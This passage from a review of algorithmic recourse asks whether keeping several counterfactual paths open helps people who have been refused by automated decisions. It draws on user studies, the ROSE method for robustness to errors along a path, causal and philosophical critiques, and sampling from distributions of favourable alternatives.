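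The tests do support the narrower finding that FACELIFT can find paths through real records, in both tabular data and images, that score higher on opportunity potential than the path to the nearest counterfactual. These paths are usually moderately longer than FACE's. The tabular tests placed no restrictions on which features could change or in which direction, so they measured how much the paths overlap when every change is allowed, not how many options remain after a step that a person cannot undo.

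## Does keeping options open help the people who must act?

Small and colleagues tested the explanatory multiverse on data sets, without human participants, so their case that it helps people rests on arguments from psychology. Other researchers' user studies and simulations are relevant to parts of that case.

### The psychological case

Small and colleagues argue for keeping options open on practical grounds, because shared steps keep their value if one path fails and because people are prone to the sunk cost fallacy. While several paths still run together, past effort counts equally towards all of them, so it gives no reason to favour one. A later split therefore leaves a shorter stretch in which sunk costs can distort the decision. After the split, the fallacy can still occur, and someone set on one destination may ignore the alternatives however close they are.

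Small and colleagues also argue that the linked paths of the multiverse suit human reasoning better than a single optimal answer. They compare these paths to the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of counterfactual statements in terms of possible worlds, some closer to the actual world than others. They also compare them to what psychologists call mental simulation, in which a person pictures a chain of events leading from one state of affairs to another. The resemblance is plausible, but people may still make poor decisions with information in a familiar form.

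Small and colleagues also concede that giving people more agency may overload them. They propose grouping similar paths by direction difference and revealing details as the person progresses. They also suggest plotting the number of changes made against the share of options still available. However, two paths that look similar in the data may differ in a way that matters to the applicant, such as whether a course has evening classes. A user study could test whether grouping reduces the burden without hiding such differences.

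### What people do with several options

Such studies are rare in this field. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 survey which found that only 21% of existing studies evaluated specific counterfactual methods with users, and only 7% compared different methods in this way.

The most relevant experiments are by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants played career counsellors advising students whose internship applications had been rejected. Each CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and participants could recommend up to four courses, each worth one star, over three semesters. The students were at risk of eviction, so they needed to reapply soon and succeed. The software that produced the explanations did not have access to the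 course timetable.

In the first experiment, with 100 participants in the analysis, Upadhyay and colleagues compared a counterfactual explanation with reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills. Seven combinations of courses led to acceptance. The counterfactual's courses took two or three semesters, depending on the timetable, and in those cases where they took three, one of the other combinations took only two. The third experiment, with 102 participants, showed two counterfactuals side by side. The table gives the average number of semesters before a successful reapplication.

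| Explanation and timetable | With counterfactuals | With reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual, takes two semesters | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| One counterfactual, takes three semesters | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Two counterfactuals, both take two semesters | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Two counterfactuals, only one takes two semesters | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Two counterfactuals, both take three semesters | 2.95 | 2.36 |

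A single counterfactual led to acceptance about as often as reason codes (78.5% and 77.2%). Two counterfactuals led to acceptance clearly more often than reason codes (88.1% against 72.3%). But when neither of the two suited the timetable, most participants followed one of them anyway and missed the faster combination. About three quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals to reason codes in both experiments. The second experiment replaced the counterfactuals with bars showing how much each skill mattered, which brought no improvement over reason codes.

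The averages leave out unsuccessful applications. In the third experiment, reason codes came with faster successes but also more failures. Upadhyay and colleagues give more weight to speed, as did their bonus scheme, which paid five cents for a success after two semesters and one cent for a success after three. Someone who could wait longer might reasonably prefer the two counterfactuals.

The row where only one of the two counterfactuals took two semesters is the most encouraging for the multiverse, because participants usually found the option that suited the student. The last row shows that a second option was of little use when it had the same flaw as the first. Software without timetable data cannot check for that flaw. FACELIFT would have the same problem, since it ranks paths by their overlap in the recorded features.

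These experiments did not test paths, because participants chose all the courses at once, did not see which steps the two counterfactuals shared, and never had to change a plan after starting it. They were also advising invented students for a few cents, which is very different from risking their own jobs or savings.

Upadhyay and colleagues showed only two counterfactuals because a large enough set would let applicants reconstruct the decision rule, which institutions want to prevent. Showing many paths with their intermediate steps would reveal more, so a bank might refuse to do it even if applicants found it useful.

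A much smaller study, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues' *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), looked at how people feel about having a choice of plans. Its 12 participants, recruited through local university students, tried to reverse a fictional loan refusal with two interfaces. The guided interface proposed a plan, asked for the user's opinion and used the answer to improve the next proposal. The exploratory interface offered one or more plans and let users edit any feature they could act on. Ratings of the two interfaces did not differ significantly on any of six scales. In their comments, several participants said that having several plans and more control was more exciting, but one found the exploratory interface slow and confusing. Participants valued the freedom to change the plans, though Esfahani and colleagues report that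 none of them used it in an elaborate way.

Removing options can also help. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises a study in which people benefited more from setting limits, such as ruling out changes to a feature, than from ranking features by priority. Such limits fit the multiverse reasonably well if the applicant sets them before the software counts the paths. Otherwise the count includes paths the applicant would never take.

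People may also read too much into explanations. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people generalise from a counterfactual about one case to other, possibly unrelated cases, and may become overconfident. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about three explanations, asking them to extract both information that the explanations could support and information that they could not. They argue that once someone has formed an unsupported reading, more information may not be enough to correct it. The interviews did not involve the multiverse, but the risk applies to it, because an applicant could easily take a map of several paths as a promise that each will work.

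### Mistakes along a path

Even a well-chosen path can fail if the person does not carry it out exactly. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, give the example of someone who plans to raise their income by $1,000 but gains only $990 because of inflation. Earlier methods allow for this by adding one random error to the final position, and the error is the same size however long the path is. The safety margin is therefore larger than necessary for short paths and too small for long ones.

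Xuan and colleagues developed ROSE (RObust SEquential recourse), which adds an error at every step. If a step is meant to bring the person to position x, the probability of their arriving at x′ instead is

p(x′) = c × N(x′; x, σ²I) × K(x′),

where N is a normal distribution centred on x, σ sets the size of typical errors, K is the estimated density of the data at x′, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The person is therefore most likely to land close to the intended position and in a region where there are plenty of records. In one example, few records have both more income and more savings than the intended position, so the person is more likely to fall short on both than to exceed both.

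The next step starts from wherever the person landed. The probabilities depend only on the current position and the next action, so Xuan and colleagues can use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses an action in each state and receives a reward for reaching a desirable state. ROSE looks for a sequence of actions that leads to approval despite the errors. The order of the actions matters because the same changes in a different order pass through different regions of the data and are subject to different errors.

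Aiming further inside the approval region leaves a person more room for mistakes but usually requires larger changes. Xuan and colleagues tested ROSE against seven other methods on three real-world data sets. They report that it was more robust and changed fewer features, while limiting the extra effort that robustness required. The result depends on how well the simulated errors match the mistakes people make.

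If errors accumulate along a path, as ROSE assumes, the longer paths that the multiverse may recommend are more likely to fail. Suppose errors are independent, their variance grows in proportion to the distance covered, and two paths end equally far inside the approval region. If the shorter path fails 5% of the time, a path 16% longer would fail about 6% of the time, and one twice as long about 12%. On the tabular data, FACELIFT's counterfactuals were up to 16% farther away than FACE's, so the added risk would be small. But on two of the data sets they were about twice as far away as those of the closest baseline, where the added risk could outweigh the benefit of having alternatives.

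However, a mistake does less harm if another approval is close by. ROSE makes a plan more tolerant of errors, while the multiverse makes it easier to switch plans when an error is too large. The applicant cares about the probability of reaching any acceptable outcome, including after a switch. Neither opportunity potential nor the failure rate of a single plan measures this.

### Changing conditions and causes

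The requirements can also change while a person is working towards them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) describe a competition with two places and four candidates. The two with the highest scores succeed, and the others are told to reach the threshold, 0.51. Both reach it and reapply, but two new candidates have joined, one of them with a higher score, so only one place is left for the two who followed the advice.

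Ceccon and colleagues simulate this process with candidates who may give up, make only some of the changes or wait before reapplying. Their method learns to set a target score that should remain high enough for a chosen period. A higher target makes the advice more reliable over time but harder to follow, and they report that their method balances the two better than existing methods do.

Having several paths offers limited protection here. If an employer closes one training scheme, an applicant who has kept another available can switch to it. But if a bank raises its threshold, every counterfactual near the old decision boundary may fail at the same time, so an applicant with ten such options would be little safer than with one. A longer path also leaves more time for the threshold to change.

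Causation raises a similar difficulty. As Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a counterfactual explanation gives the values that would lead to a different decision, but not the action that would produce them.

This affects how much paths overlap. Suppose an applicant could qualify with a higher income, or with a somewhat higher income and a degree. In the data, any increase in income brings the applicant closer to both. But if the extra money comes from an evening job, the applicant may have no time left to study, which would rule out the degree. A promotion, by contrast, may raise both income and savings, and so bring the applicant closer to an alternative that appeared to require separate effort.

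Causes also take time to have an effect. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) uses a graph of causal relations to include time in the cost of recourse, and finds that the feasibility of an action can vary considerably when time is included. Beretta also warns that methods that ignore time may worsen inequalities for disadvantaged groups. Small and colleagues leave a causal version of the multiverse to future work.

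### Choices on paper and real opportunities

Philosophers who write about recourse hold that agency requires more than a number of available choices. Huang and Grote describe an account by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien based on the capability approach, which distinguishes what people achieve from their real opportunities to achieve it. On this account, recommendations must be actionable, sufficiently diverse, and suited to the time and costs that each person can accept. The multiverse is also meant to offer diverse options, but the number of paths does not show whether a person can follow them. For example, an applicant who cannot work extra shifts because of childcare gains nothing from three paths that all require them.

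Huang and Grote also describe an account by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who value recourse because people need to be able to plan their lives. People can plan only if the rules are regular and understandable enough for them to reach a goal by more than luck. This account gives a stronger reason to value the multiverse, since a plan that still works after a setback is worth more than one that works only if everything goes well. The benefit still depends on the decision rule being stable.

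Both accounts concern decisions that the applicant accepts as legitimate. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a better future decision, from contestability, which gives a person grounds to demand that an institution revoke a past one. If a candidate would have got an interview had their race been different, a list of ways to improve their CV puts the burden on the wrong party, even if it keeps many options open.

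Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that recourse usually begins after someone has fixed the target, such as credit, admission or a job. For decisions that shape a life, Ji asks how that target came to seem desirable and whether the person can still revise it. Ji argues that meaningful choice can be an illusion even when options are abundant, because the system presenting them can also narrow what people consider worth pursuing.

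The objection is weak for an applicant who knows what the loan is for. It is much stronger when the recommended path involves a degree or a change of career, because the person may want something different by the end. Small and colleagues partly answer it by allowing for several desirable outcomes, but those outcomes are all classes that the model's designers chose.

Small and colleagues themselves point out that the choices may be unequally distributed. People in remote clusters of the data, such as members of a protected group with few records, may receive few paths or none. Small and colleagues present the framework's ability to reveal such disparities as an advantage.

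The meaning of the disparity is less clear, because missing records and missing opportunities look the same in the graph. If 21 refused applicants are all closer to one another than to anyone else, all 20 links from each of their records stay within the group, and FACELIFT finds no path to approval for any of them. Some may have good options that nobody in the data has used, while others may face real barriers. An auditor would need evidence from outside the graph to distinguish these cases.

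### Sampling from a distribution of alternatives

There are other ways to offer several options. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, model all the favourable alternatives for one person as a probability distribution. They first learn p⁺, the distribution of cases with a favourable outcome. For a person at x⁻, they then give each alternative x the probability

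p(x | x⁻) = p⁺(x) × exp(−δ‖x − x⁻‖₁ − ν‖x − x⁻‖₀) / Z.

The first norm measures the total size of the changes, and the second counts the features changed. δ and ν set how strongly the method favours small changes and few changes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most probable alternatives are therefore realistic and fairly close to the person's current situation.

The method excludes changes that the person cannot make, draws up to 10,000 samples and discards any that the classifier would reject or that break known causal rules. It then groups the rest and returns one sample from each group, so the number of recommendations varies from person to person. The average was between 2.7 and 4.1 on the three tabular data sets, which is easier to choose from than the ten that two of the other methods usually returned.

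On German Credit, the method developed by Sabu and colleagues gave each person about 3.5 recommendations on average, nearly all of which changed a different set of features. LiCE, an existing method that favours likely counterfactuals, returned ten that amounted to little more than one strategy. A version of LiCE without that preference returned 7.7 distinct strategies out of ten, but they were less plausible. The new method found at least one feasible counterfactual for everyone tested on all three data sets. Its advantage in plausibility is partly a result of how Sabu and colleagues measured it, because they used the same distribution, p⁺, from which their method starts.

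Unlike a count of options, the distribution shows which alternatives are more likely. It also stays within limits on what a person can change, which FACELIFT's tabular tests did not impose. But each sample is only a destination, so the distribution does not show the steps towards it, their order, or whether the first step towards one alternative rules out another. A method such as FACE could find paths to the sampled destinations, but it needs individual records, and Sabu and colleagues designed their method to work without those records after training.
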